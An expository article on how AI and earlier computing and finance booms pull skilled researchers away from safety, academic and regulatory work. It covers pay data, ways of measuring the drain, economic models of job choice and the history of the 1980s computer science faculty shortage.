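# How technology booms draw talent away from safety and public-interest research

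## What a talent drain is and how it is measured

A talent drain is a fall in the number or ability of skilled people in one kind of work, caused by better offers in another. The people who can build an advanced AI system are largely the same people who could study its dangers, teach the next cohort of students or inspect AI developers for a government, and there may be only a few thousand of them. AI developers now pay far more than the other employers. In *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gives rough figures for annual pay of $50,000 for a postdoc (a researcher on a temporary contract after the PhD), $1 million for an ordinary researcher at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models), and more than $30 million for a few top researchers. The highest figures rest on news reports, but the gap would still be very large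 if they were halved.

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier (2026) write as academics who stayed while friends and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Texas left for AI companies. They fear that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build. They add that company staff use models months ahead of any available to the public, so those who stay outside also know less about the models they are meant to judge.

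How large a talent drain looks depends largely on who is counted. In 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese news report, a recruiter guesses that about 200 people in China can lead a model's large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 people in the United States who had published mainly on AI or a neighbouring subject. An employer that hired ten people would take 5% of the first group but only about 0.02% of the second.

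### Which work is losing people

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Safety research is the wider field, which also includes testing for dangerous abilities and protecting against misuse. Public-interest research can be on any subject, but it is done mainly for public benefit in universities, governments or nonprofits, and is openly published. It includes some, but not all, alignment and safety research. An oversight body is a government organisation that tests, inspects or regulates AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

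Frontier developers do safety research too, though their safety teams are small next to the companies' other work. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated very roughly that the people in these teams might fit on one transatlantic flight. A university researcher who joins Anthropic to work on alignment leaves public-interest research but stays in safety research, and may get more done there with more computing power. But the move changes who decides what gets studied and published. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, open with the case of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company dismissed her in December 2020, after a dispute with senior managers over a paper on the risks of large language models. One dismissal cannot establish how often companies suppress awkward findings, but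 it does show why a count of safety researchers is incomplete if it ignores who employs them.

### Five quantities in one word

"Drain" can refer to how many people leave, who leaves, how many remain once new entrants are counted, what work is lost, or what that work was worth to the public. A drain can be large by one of these measures and small by another.

Departures are the easiest sign of a talent drain to count, but the count can overstate the loss because it leaves out arrivals. Meta lost 785 research scientists in a year but hired 778, a net loss of seven, according to second-hand figures that 宁 (2026) relays from a staff-tracking service in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*. Jurowetzki and colleagues traced researchers through the affiliations printed on their papers and found a growing net flow from universities into industry, though a fair number of people also moved from industry into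 academia. Much of what the press calls a talent war takes nobody out of public work, because it moves people from one company to another. Euronews (2026) describes one example, Meta's attempts to recruit from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Departure counts can also understate a loss. A student who goes straight from a PhD to a company never appears as a departure, though a university may have lost a future professor.

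A talent drain involves selection, meaning that those who leave differ from those who stay. In the sample that Jurowetzki and colleagues assembled, people who switched from academia to industry averaged 4.2 citations per paper, against 1.3 for people who stayed in academia throughout. Researchers in deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, were also more likely to leave. A university that loses a tenth of its staff this way loses more than a tenth of its influence. The pay gap is not a reliable measure of that loss because of what economists call the superstar effect. Epoch AI points out that a slight edge in ability can command a far higher salary when one person's work reaches a billion users and several good researchers cannot substitute for one excellent one.

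The number of researchers in public work can grow even as many leave for companies and industry's share of researchers rises. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI researchers, 500 in public work and 500 in companies. Over ten years, 300 of the public researchers leave for companies, and 2,000 new people finish their training, of whom 700 enter public work and 1,300 join companies. Public work now has 900 people and companies have 2,100. Public work has grown by 80 percent, although 60 percent of its original staff have left and industry's share has risen from 50 to 70 percent.

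The example can also account for ability. Suppose 100 of the original 500 people could lead a research group, 80 of them were among those who left, and only 30 of the newcomers can lead one so far. Public work now has 50 people who can lead a group, down from 100. This is a talent drain by this section's definition, even though the workforce has nearly doubled.

The first half of the example is close to what happened in the United States. Akcigit and colleagues found that the number of AI researchers in academia rose from about 3,800 around 2000 to about 12,000 around 2020, while the number in industry rose from 3,500 to 22,500. Industry's share therefore grew from 48 to 65 percent even though the academic group tripled. The academic count includes PhD students and adjuncts (teachers on short contracts), so the number of professors may not have tripled. The growing share of students and adjuncts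 probably also helps explain why the average real pay of AI academics fell by 22 percent. "Industry" means any employer outside higher education, so a professor who left to join a nonprofit safety group would be counted as moving to industry.

Published papers are the usual measure of lost research. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, estimate that the public record loses about 1,050 AI papers a year, and nearly 2,000 in other parts of computer science, because researchers choose six large technology companies over academic posts. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure that could err in either direction. It would be too high if researchers publish more than usual just before a move, to attract a recruiter, because part of the later fall would be a return to normal. It would be too low if the movers' output was growing faster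 than their peers' and would have kept growing. The calculation also compares the movers with people who got tenure-track jobs, and universities may not have had enough of those jobs for everyone who went to a company.

The number of missing papers does not measure public loss, because some papers matter to nobody and a researcher in a company may produce a patent, a product or a safer model instead. Evidence on quality is mixed even within academic publishing. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who moved to the big companies became less likely to publish anything that others cited, yet relatively more likely to publish AI papers in the top tenth for citations. High pay does not prove that researchers benefit the public more in companies, either. Epoch AI compares the race between developers to high-frequency trading, where firms spend fortunes to act a fraction of a second sooner,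 with almost no benefit to society. Akcigit and colleagues, who have the best pay data in the field, decline to say how researchers should be split between universities and companies, because that would require a model of how knowledge is produced and who profits from it.

### The missing comparison

All five quantities have the same limitation. Measuring the boom's effect requires knowing what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Without the boom, a professor who joined a company in 2018 might have stayed in academia for thirty years, or might have left anyway to work at a bank.

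The trouble is worse for whole institutions than for individuals, because other people react. Someone may fill the empty post. Students may enter the field because of the salaries, and some of them will end up in public work; economists call this growth in trained people a supply response. In the invented country, if only 50 public researchers would have left without the boom and only 400 graduates would have joined, public work would have ended with 850 people, fewer than the 900 it has. If 600 graduates would have joined, it would have ended with 1,050, and the boom has left it with 150 fewer. Staffing records would be the same in both cases, because they don't show how many graduates would have joined without the boom.

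One way to estimate how a researcher's career would have gone without a move to industry is to follow a similar researcher who stayed in academia. Jurowetzki and colleagues paired each mover with a stayer who resembled them in field, gender, yearly papers and citations, and number of years on record. The estimate is less reliable if the two differ in traits left out of the matching. Two people with the same publication record may differ in how much they care about money or open science, and those preferences are likely to decide who moves.

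A better stand-in comes from a natural experiment, a change that affected some people or places and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Researchers often analyse such changes by difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose researchers who join companies go from four papers a year to two, while a comparison group goes from four to five. A before-and-after count gives a loss of two papers a year. Difference-in-differences gives a loss of three, because the movers' output fell by two while their peers' rose by one. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that their output would have changed by equal amounts without the move. This is called the parallel-trends assumption. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before the move, but not whether they would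 have continued to do so, because they can't observe what the movers would have published had they stayed.

The measured effect of moving to industry depends largely on the comparison group. Akcigit and colleagues compare academics who moved to industry with academics who moved to another academic job, excluding those who stayed in their jobs. This ensures that everyone in both groups was willing to change jobs, but it doesn't account for whatever led some to choose a company and others a university.

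A study by Miserocchi and colleagues comes closer to a natural experiment. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main places to publish AI research, releases every submission with its referees' scores and the final decision. Papers with high scores nearly always get in and those with low scores rarely do, but the outcome for papers in the middle depends heavily on which editor handles them. Among about 18,000 people who submitted for the first time between 2017 and 2020, the three economists compared accepted authors with rejected ones, giving more weight to rejected authors whose scores, background and job history resembled those of the accepted. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six big companies by about 3 percentage points a year later, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that.

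This is good evidence that companies recruit on visible signs of research ability, which helps explain who leaves. It cannot show whether universities ended up with fewer able people, because the chance variation it uses comes from an editor's decision, not from the surge in pay. Measuring the effect of the surge would require comparing departments exposed to the boom with similar ones that were not, but AI companies recruit from everywhere.

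### Surveys, records, adverts and cases

Surveys can show what people intend and why, and they can include people who never publish. Their results can be generalized only if respondents resemble non-respondents. Linked records, which join a person's publications to payroll or tax files, can show where people went and what they earned, but the data are usually some years late. Job adverts can show which skills employers want, but not whom they hire. Case reports, like Chandar and Frazier's, can show how a particular choice came about, but not how common it is.

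Even basic facts about the AI labor market remain uncertain. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) concluded that demand for AI talent appeared to be outgrowing the supply from US universities, but noted that its economists could assess demand only to a limited extent.

Linked records matter here because the easier method, counting papers, loses track of people who join companies and then publish far less. Paper counts can even be misleading about which way researchers are moving. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has fallen notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021, and *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a 14 percent decline since 2020 in the proportion of AI papers with industry funding. These declines more likely reflect companies publishing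 less, or publishing through their own channels, than researchers returning to universities. In the employment records that Akcigit and colleagues used, the yearly rate at which AI researchers left academia was still rising in the early 2020s.

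## What economic theory predicts when one sector's pay surges

Several economic models describe how people such as scientists, entrepreneurs, bankers and regulators choose between jobs. In nearly all of them, a surge in one sector's pay draws people into it. The models differ on which people move and whether the public loses, mostly because of assumptions that researchers could check against data.

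### Which people go

The oldest of these models comes from the economist A. D. Roy, who in 1951 described a community where each person has some skill at two trades and works at whichever pays them more. Williams (2015) applies a loose version of the model to scientists in *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes. People sort by comparative advantage, so someone good at both trades chooses the one where their advantage over other people earns them the most.

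In Roy's model, whether a pay surge draws the best people out of public work depends on how closely skill at public research is related to skill at company research. If the two skills are almost the same and companies pay much more for excellence than public employers do, the best researchers will already be in companies, and a rise in company pay will draw away the best of those who remain. If the skills are largely unrelated and each employer pays people for how well they do its own kind of work, public employers will have many people who are unusually good at public work. A rise in company pay will then mostly take those who were only slightly better off in public work, and the average ability of those who stay could go up.

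Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991) argue in *The Allocation of Talent* that the highest ability is often general, so a person with great intelligence and energy could be among the best entrepreneurs, lawyers or officials. Such people will choose the occupation with the strongest superstar effect, where slightly greater ability brings much greater pay, as long as their contracts let them keep much of what their ability earns. To show what a boom does, the paper imagines two sectors that each have a fixed number of firms and are identical except that one sells its product at a higher price. The ablest people gain the most from a place in the high-price sector, so they outbid everyone else for it. If these people then improve the sector's technology, the sector becomes even more attractive.

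The public can lose when people follow private returns, which may differ from their work's value to society. The clearest case is rent seeking, which means capturing existing wealth instead of creating more. But Murphy and colleagues also find that talent can be wasted when both sectors are productive. In their growth model, each sector improves at a rate set by its ablest entrepreneur. Society would do best if the two ablest people worked in different sectors, but both choose the one that pays more, where the second-ablest adds nothing to the rate of progress. The assumption that one person sets the pace is extreme, and able people may benefit from working near each other. Still, this case is the closest to the worry about AI, because it doesn't require company research to be useless.

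Murphy and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their argument. They compared economic growth between 1970 and 1985 with the shares of college students studying engineering and law in 91 countries. An extra ten percentage points in engineering was associated with growth about 0.5 percentage points a year faster, and an extra ten in law with growth 0.3 points slower, though the law result could easily be chance. Once they accounted for investment, schooling, government spending and political upheaval, the link with engineering disappeared in the full sample. The link with law was statistically significant only among the 55 countries with more than 10,000 students. Enrolment also doesn't measure how able the students were.

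A well-paid sector can also make other people more productive. Shakhnov's *How wealth inequality entices talent into finance* presents a model in which talented bankers help investors find talented entrepreneurs. Finance still attracts too many people in this model, because each person who becomes a banker leaves investors with one fewer good entrepreneur to fund and has no reason to take that loss into account.

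### What people give up for freedom and public work

Many scientists care about more than pay. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, measured how much salary they give up for the freedom to do science by comparing job offers made to the same person. The study used new biology PhDs, who often had more than one offer before they accepted a job. Comparing different people's salaries could give the wrong answer, because companies that let their staff publish may also hire better scientists, who would earn more anywhere. Offers that gave the PhDs some freedom over their research, or encouraged them to publish, came with lower salaries. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, put the difference at roughly 20 to 30 percent of salary.

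That figure probably combines two opposing effects, which Williams explains in her teaching slides. Scientists who enjoy open research will accept less money to do it. But a company that takes part in open science may learn of useful discoveries sooner, and may share some of the gain with its researchers. If so, scientists value open research at more than the difference in salaries.

The estimate also covers only people willing to consider both kinds of job. Aghion and colleagues imagine that some scientists would join a company for 25 percent more pay and others would not join at any salary. The second group never collects company offers, so the data would show a 25 percent difference and miss the strongest preferences against company work. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found similar variation. Some would give up publishing for no extra pay while others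 wanted a large premium, and abler and better-trained scientists tended to want more.

Suppose a public job pays 100, a company job pays 150, and the amount of pay people would give up to do public work is spread evenly from 0 to 200. The pay gap is 50, so the three-quarters of people who would give up more than that choose public work. If company pay rises to 250, the gap grows to 150 and only a quarter still choose public work. In a field of 1,000 people, public employers would go from 750 workers to 250, and the field would have to triple in size for them to have 750 again.

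Public employers have more trouble keeping the ablest researchers. Suppose companies pay the ablest 1.5 times as much as other researchers, while public employers pay everyone the same. Before the boom, the ablest could earn 225 in a company, 125 more than in public work, and 37.5 percent of them choose public work. After the boom, they could earn 375 in a company. The gap of 275 is more than any of them would give up, so none choose public work, even if the field triples in size. Public employers could recover their old share of ordinary researchers by raising pay to 200, but they would have to pay the ablest 250 to recover their old share of that group.

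The zero comes from assuming that nobody would give up more than 200. If a few people would refuse any company offer, the share would stay above zero, and Stern's method misses those people.

### Which research companies do better

So far this section has treated research as one kind of work. Aghion and colleagues ask which stages of it belong in universities and which in companies. University scientists choose what to work on. A company can direct its scientists to the most valuable task, but has to pay them more to give up that choice. Suppose a drug needs ten stages of research and will be worth $10 billion if all ten succeed. At the last stage, salaries are tiny compared with the drug's value, so it makes sense for a company to direct everyone to that work. At the first stage, there might be one chance in a thousand that the other nine will succeed, so success at that stage is worth only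 about $10 million. If company scientists cost $200,000 a year and academics $100,000, it may be better to use academics, even though some of them will switch to other problems.

In the simplest version, a stage belongs in a company when

p × V > z

where p is the probability that directed work on the stage succeeds, V is the value of that success, and z is the extra pay a scientist would want for working on an approach they dislike. A boom raises V, so the best moment for companies to take over comes earlier. Some of the movement out of universities during a boom may therefore be good for research.

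Companies can also take over research too soon. Aghion and colleagues give an example of a project with eight stages. Leaving the first three to academics is the best plan and gives a 7.8 percent chance of success. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4 percent, because at company salaries it is worth hiring only about two scientists for the second stage. The calculation treats academic labour as free, which exaggerates the difference. A company may also ignore a promising side branch of the research that is far from any product, while some academics would follow it out of interest.

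Their model cannot show a talent drain, however, because they assume an unlimited supply of scientists, so a company that hires one never leaves a university short. A later paper by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, uses mouse genetics to test the related prediction that private researchers concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents.

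### When money raises pay instead of research

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, assumes nearly the opposite, that the number of scientists changes little when pay rises. Most research and development spending goes on salaries, so if governments spend more and there are few extra people to hire, much of the money goes into higher pay for existing researchers. For example, if a budget grows by 20 percent and pay rises by 10 percent, the budget buys only about 9 percent more research.

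Goolsbee found in US wage data that government research spending raised scientists' pay, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose skills the defence industry wanted. *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a column on the study, reports that civil, mining and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise, so a general increase in engineers' pay is less likely to explain the result. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of research funding's effects may be 30 to 50 percent too high, and that government money displaces some private research by making scientists more expensive for companies.

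AI companies are driving up what public employers pay for researchers. A $1 million grant pays for ten researchers at $100,000 each but only five at $200,000. Larger grants would help the institution that receives them, but if every public funder offered them, part of the money would only push salaries higher. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, similarly argues for training more scientists, because extra research spending may achieve little without them.

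### Banks and their regulators

A regulator can lose staff to the companies it supervises. Bond and Glode (2014), in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, model workers who choose between banking and regulation. They assume that regulatory work brings a benefit besides pay, such as a sense of public service or training that is useful later. In their model, this benefit leaves regulators with less able workers.

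In their example, highly skilled workers succeed at two tasks in three and less skilled workers at one in three, and each success earns a bank 300. Competition between banks therefore pushes average pay to 200 for the highly skilled and 100 for the less skilled. Both groups would accept 50 less to work for a regulator, which can therefore hire them for 150 and 50. Highly skilled workers succeed twice as often but cost the regulator three times as much, so a regulator that wants as many useful investigations as its budget allows will hire less skilled workers first, and highly skilled workers only if it runs out of less skilled ones.

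Suppose a boom doubles bank pay to 400 for more-skilled workers and 200 for less-skilled ones. The regulatory agency then has to offer 350 and 150, and a budget that used to pay for 300 less-skilled people pays for 100. If workers have many levels of skill instead of two, those above some cutoff work for banks and the rest work for regulatory agencies. A boom lowers the cutoff, so the ablest regulators leave. Fewer and less able regulators then watch more bankers, and misconduct rises. Poor enforcement also makes banking more profitable for the dishonest, which further raises the pay that agencies have to offer. Because of this feedback, two countries with similar budgets could end up with very different amounts of misconduct. Liberty Street Economics (2015), the New York Fed's research blog, reports that more people joined US banking regulators in bad economic times. This fits the prediction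 that booms reduce the number of regulators, but it doesn't test whether the ablest ones leave.

Bond and Glode draw two conclusions that go against common proposals. A bigger budget buys more supervision but doesn't narrow the skill gap, because the regulator does best by hiring more of the less skilled workers. Closing the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates, could weaken regulators. Some people accept low pay early in their careers because they expect to join a bank later, and without that prospect they would cost more to hire.

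They also find that the outcome is efficient for a given budget, meaning that no reshuffling of workers could make some people better off without making others worse off. The budget itself may still be the wrong size. The result also assumes that a bank's profit on a successful project equals the project's value to society, and that several less skilled investigators can do the work of one excellent investigator. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. Companies may pay for talent partly to beat each other to the same discovery. And if only an excellent inspector could find a dangerous flaw in a model, hiring several less skilled ones would not uncover it.

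### When the simple assumptions fail

The field in the worked example could not triple at once, because training takes time. Suppose it doesn't grow for five years, while the first students attracted by the boom finish their training, and then grows by 10 percent a year. Public employers would get back to 750 people between 16 and 17 years after the surge. Slow training can also set off cycles, because students who enter at the peak may graduate after pay has fallen. That would hurt those graduates but help public employers, who could hire from an unusually large class at ordinary salaries.

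How many of the ablest researchers leave depends on whether companies pay more for their ability. If a talent for public research earned them nothing extra in a company, they would behave like everyone else, and the share of them in public research would fall from 75 to 25 percent. Stronger attachment to public work, which the result in *The Price of Silence* suggests they may have, would keep some of them there, but most would still leave. If the pay they would give up to do public work ranged from 0 to 300, and companies still paid them 1.5 times as much as others, their share would fall from about 58 percent before the boom to 8 percent after it.

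Money from the boom could flow back into public work through taxes or donations. Raising public pay from 100 to 150 would increase the share of researchers in public work from 25 to 50 percent, provided that companies did not raise their own offers in response. Some researchers may also return once they are rich. Bond and Glode point out that the satisfaction of public work can be worth more money to a wealthy person than to a poor one, so some people might earn a fortune first and join a regulator later. If the boom made people wealthy enough that the pay they would give up for public work ranged from 0 to 400, 62.5 percent would choose it even with public pay still at 100. A count covering only the first few years of the boom would not include those who return later.

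A more important technology may also make public work on it more attractive. If everyone were willing to give up 100 more in pay to do that work, so that the amounts ran from 100 to 300, the overall share would return to 75 percent, and one in eight of the most able people would choose public work. But company jobs may become more attractive for the same reason, especially to people who believe they can do most for safety by working directly on the most capable models. Public employers benefit only if the appeal of public work grows more than the appeal of company jobs.

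### How to test the predictions

Most of these tests need measures of ability from before the surge, because a person's job affects how much they later publish and earn. They also need people whose pay gap grew by different amounts, such as researchers in neighbouring fields. Jurowetzki and colleagues' citation counts fit the prediction that the most able researchers leave first, but they don't show that a wider pay gap caused the moves.

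| Prediction | Data that would support it | Data that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The ablest leave first when skills carry over between sectors | As the pay gap widens, exits rise most among people with the strongest earlier records | Exits rise equally at all levels of ability, or most among weaker researchers |
| Talent follows private reward even when its social value is lower | Able people enter the best-paid work although its benefits to outsiders are smaller than those of the work they left | Benefits to outsiders are at least as large in the work they enter |
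| Scientists accept less pay for freedom | Among offers to the same person, jobs with more freedom pay less | Those jobs pay as much or more |
| Companies that take over early-stage research too soon do less of it | After a takeover, fewer people work on early-stage problems and side branches | Companies put as many people on them as universities did |
| Extra money mostly raises pay while supply is slow to grow | Pay jumps at first, and the number of researchers grows only as new students graduate | The number of researchers grows quickly and pay hardly moves |
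| A boom weakens regulators | Able staff leave and misconduct rises in booms, and both reverse in slumps | Staffing and misconduct do not follow the industry's pay |
| Public employers recover numbers before they recover ability | Staff numbers return to their old level while people able to lead a research group remain scarce | Numbers and ability recover together |

Misconduct is the hardest of these to measure because a weakened regulator catches fewer offenders. Recorded misconduct could fall during a boom even as actual misconduct rose. Researchers would need cases that came to light in other ways, such as through lawsuits, whistleblowers or the collapse of a company after the boom.

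## Earlier booms in computing and finance

Companies began drawing large numbers of computer scientists out of universities in the late 1970s, as the personal computer arrived and students crowded into the subject. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds university research, held a workshop in November 1978 that gave an early warning. Bell, Galler and colleagues published the results in *Rejuvenating experimental computer science*, usually called the Feldman report after Jerome Feldman, one of its editors. It dealt with research that involves building and testing real hardware and software. According to the National Research Council's *Academic Careers for Experimental Computer Scientists and Engineers* (1994), the report attributed the low number of new PhDs mainly to a lack of computers. Three of the six people who wrote it worked for Digital Equipment,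 IBM and Bell Labs, which employed many such researchers.

### The shortage of 1980

In July 1980, the heads of computer science departments met at Snowbird, Utah. According to the *ACM president's letter* of June 1981, 56 of the 83 departments that granted PhDs in the subject in the United States and Canada sent someone. Stanford's *What happened during the downturn in the 1980s?*, a history by the computer scientist Eric Roberts, gives the figures from the meeting's report. Universities produced 248 computer science PhDs in 1979, and fewer than 100 of these graduates chose academic careers, although more than 650 academic posts were open to them. The number of US faculty with PhDs rose by 4 percent between 1975 and 1979, from 805 to 837, while undergraduate demand grew by 15 to 20 percent a year, enough to raise it by at least 75 percent over the same four years.

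Departments filled most of their open posts, even though there were six or seven for every new candidate. In the same letter, *Eating Our Seed Corn* (1981), Peter Denning, then president of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), gave recruiting results for 53 departments. On average, each had 3.6 open posts in 1979–80 and filled 2.5 of them, or about 70 percent. That comes to about 130 people, more than all the new PhDs who had chosen academic careers the year before, so some of the recruits must have come from other universities, other fields or abroad. Half of the open posts were to replace people who had left, and hiring a professor from another university leaves a vacancy there.

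Denning's title, about eating the seed corn, was already a common phrase for what companies were doing. A farmer who eats the seed corn has nothing to plant the next year, and companies that hired professors and doctoral students were likewise taking the people who would have trained their future staff. Each company gained from its own hires, but the resulting shortage of teachers hurt the whole industry.

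*Computer Manpower*, a 1982 paper from NSF by Kent Curtis, reported a survey of why faculty moved. Working conditions ranked first, including heavy teaching, uncertain tenure and difficulty getting money for conferences. Research opportunities ranked second and salary third. People may understate how much money matters to them in a survey, but the ranking fits the Feldman report's complaint about equipment. It also shows that a pay gap can do damage indirectly. Once some professors have left for better pay, those who remain have more students each, and they may then leave because of the work.

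Universities' responses made this worse. In an NSF survey of engineering schools that Curtis cites, 80 percent had raised teaching loads, 66 percent were relying more on graduate students or part-time teachers, and 35 percent said that faculty had less opportunity for research. Doctoral students could see how their professors lived, which did not attract them to faculty jobs.

Curtis did not think there was a crisis outside universities. Companies could hire physicists, mathematicians or economists and train them as programmers, so high pay soon brought in more workers. But universities hired only people with PhDs, who took years to train, and almost nobody moved between academic fields. Curtis suggested relaxing the PhD requirement and giving good teachers with master's degrees a proper career. Business schools already managed with about one new doctorate for every 200 bachelor's degrees,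 because they borrowed teachers from other departments.

In the summer of 1984, nearly 400 professors of mathematics, physics, chemistry and other subjects were learning to teach computing, according to the Stanford history, on courses that lasted from two weeks to three years part-time. At Southeast Missouri State University, none of the 13 people in the computer science department had a doctorate in the subject, and the chairman said the university could not have afforded anyone who did. Research universities mostly kept faculty trained in computer science, while smaller colleges filled their posts with people from other fields. Roberts credits these people with saving the subject at many institutions. But a mathematician with a summer's training could teach an introductory course and was unlikely to supervise a thesis, so a fully staffed department could still have lost much of its ability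 to do research.

Other departments turned students away. Berkeley admitted only students with perfect grades to its computing major in the mid-1980s. Wellesley College, where Roberts ran the department, made six job offers in 1982–83 before anyone accepted, and set a minimum grade for the major in 1983. Roberts later left for a research lab. By 1994, US universities were awarding 42 percent fewer bachelor's degrees in computer science than at the peak. Roberts attributes the drop to the admission limits, since students were still interested and jobs were still plentiful, and argues that the limits gave the subject an unwelcoming reputation even at colleges without them. If so, much of the harm from the drain fell on students who never got to study computing. But the National Academies' 1992 review, *Computing the Future*, found no agreement about the cause. Some thought that personal computers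 had made the subject less mysterious, or that students who had learned programming at school no longer felt they needed a degree in it.

### How the shortage ended

The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, credits a joint effort by government, companies and universities. The department heads had asked for computers as good as those in the best company labs, money to support PhD students until they finished, and more faculty posts. NSF paid for equipment through its Coordinated Experimental Research programme, and companies added grants. Both also funded doctoral students, and several companies required the students they funded to promise to pursue an academic career. Universities created new posts. Companies also worked together to limit their recruiting from universities, which the association thought would be harder to repeat in the late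 1990s because many more employers were hiring.

The results took years to appear. The annual Taulbee survey of computing departments, whose figures the National Academies reproduce, recorded 230 new PhDs in 1981, only 256 in 1984, 412 in 1986 and 625 in 1989. The association puts the figure at about 1,000 by 1990, though this count probably covers more departments or more kinds of degree. Gries and Marsh (1990), in *The 1988-89 Taulbee survey report*, counted 2,550 faculty in 129 departments. That is about 20 per department, up from about 11 in 1980, though the two counts may not include quite the same people. *The 1988 snowbird report* declared the severe crisis over.

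It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the rescue, because no similar country or subject had the boom without it. The number of computing bachelor's degrees had been climbing since the 1970s, and in the 1980s a computer science PhD typically came eight or nine years after the bachelor's degree. Many people who received PhDs in 1989 had therefore entered the subject before the rescue could have influenced them. Some would have gone on to a PhD without any new programme, although they would still have needed equipment and supervisors. Limits on student numbers also helped end the shortage by reducing the need for teachers.

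Whatever the cause, the supply of new PhDs overshot demand. By 1992, new PhDs and their supervisors were complaining that academic jobs were hard to find, at least in the leading research departments. The number of PhDs awarded each year then fell from 1,074 in 1990–91 to 894 in 1996–97. As the internet boom grew, the number of academic posts advertised in the association's newsletter doubled in two years, and some departments again could not fill their jobs. Slow training can produce this kind of cycle, which here went from shortage to surplus and back to shortage in less than twenty years.

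### What happened when finance took the engineers

Banks and investment firms began to pay more than other employers during the 1980s. The finance boom is more useful than the computing boom for measuring harm because governments deregulated finance at different times and to different degrees. Economists can compare places where finance was becoming more attractive with places where it was not.

Kneer (2013), in *Finance as a Magnet for the Best and Brightest*, did this for 13 manufacturing industries in 13 countries, most of them European, between 1980 and 2005. An index from 0 to 1 measures how far each country had liberalised its financial sector each year. As the index rose, graduates worked more hours in finance. If finance was taking them from manufacturing, industries that depend on research should have suffered more than industries that don't. Kneer therefore compared the two kinds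 of industry within each country, using a model that in simplified form is

growth = β × (R&D intensity × liberalisation) + γ × (need for outside finance × liberalisation) + controls

R&D intensity is an industry's research spending as a share of its assets. A negative β means that liberalisation did more harm, or less good, to research-heavy industries than to others. The second term accounts for liberalisation also making it easier to raise money, which helps industries that need it. The controls remove the effects of shocks to every industry in a country in the same year, such as a recession, or to the same industry everywhere, such as a new technology.

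When growth means growth in value added (an industry's output minus what it buys from other industries), β is −3.65. A fairly research-heavy industry such as rubber and plastics has an R&D intensity of 0.0233, and a less research-heavy one such as food has 0.0101. The average country's index rose by 0.53 over the period, so the estimated effect is

−3.65 × (0.0233 − 0.0101) × 0.53 ≈ −0.026

Growth in rubber and plastics fell by 2.6 percentage points relative to growth in food. Growth in productivity and graduate employment also slowed more in research-heavy industries.

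Kneer gives good reasons to doubt that governments liberalised because research-heavy industries were already doing badly. Many of the reforms followed European Union rules, and earlier industrial performance did not predict them. A more serious worry is that European countries were also opening their markets to each other's goods at the same time. Kneer finds the employment result in growth rates but not in levels. The effect is also surprisingly large for the loss of some graduates, since a gap of 2.6 points a year would shift the relative size of two industries by about a quarter over ten years.

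D'Acunto and Frésard (2018), in *Finance, Talent Allocation, and Growth*, found much less damage. They studied 24 countries between 1970 and 2005 and looked for periods when pay in finance, relative to other sectors, grew faster than the value added by each skilled worker there. In those periods, skilled workers did move into finance, and more innovative industries lost more of them. But a typical rise in this gap between pay and value added was associated with a fall of only 0.5 percentage points in the share of skilled workers in other industries, which averaged 16 percent, and the largest rises with a fall of only 1.5 points. They found no link to later growth, patents, scientific articles or the number of students taking science degrees.

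These two results conflict less than they seem to. Kneer compares research-heavy industries with others, and these can fall behind without any visible change in a country's total growth. The two studies also rely on different events. D'Acunto and Frésard report that their measure did not rise systematically when countries deregulated, because value added in finance rose along with pay. But their measure can make the pay of people who help banks overcharge customers look deserved, because overcharging raises the value added of finance. They also argue that since they had enough data to detect the small movement of workers, they had enough to detect an effect on growth. But growth varies for many more reasons than employment does, so a small effect on it would be easy to miss.

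*Finance and the reallocation of scientific, engineering and mathematical talent* (Marin and Vona, 2023) provides the best measure of this movement in the United States. It uses census data to calculate the share of all hours worked by science, engineering and mathematics graduates that went to finance. That share rose from 4 percent in 1980 to 6.8 percent in 2019, and from 3.5 to 6.9 percent among those with postgraduate education. Finance's share of all hours worked in the economy stayed at about 5 percent, but the sector replaced other staff with graduates, especially technical ones. The early figures are estimates because the census did not record what people had studied until 2009. Marin and Vona assumed that each type of job had employed the same mix of graduates before 2009 as it did afterward, which probably makes the early increase look slightly too small.

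The rest of the economy also gained technical graduates. Their share of hours worked in high-tech manufacturing rose from 8 to 19 percent. The supply of these graduates was growing fast, and finance took a larger share of it, as industry did with AI researchers in Akcigit and colleagues' data.

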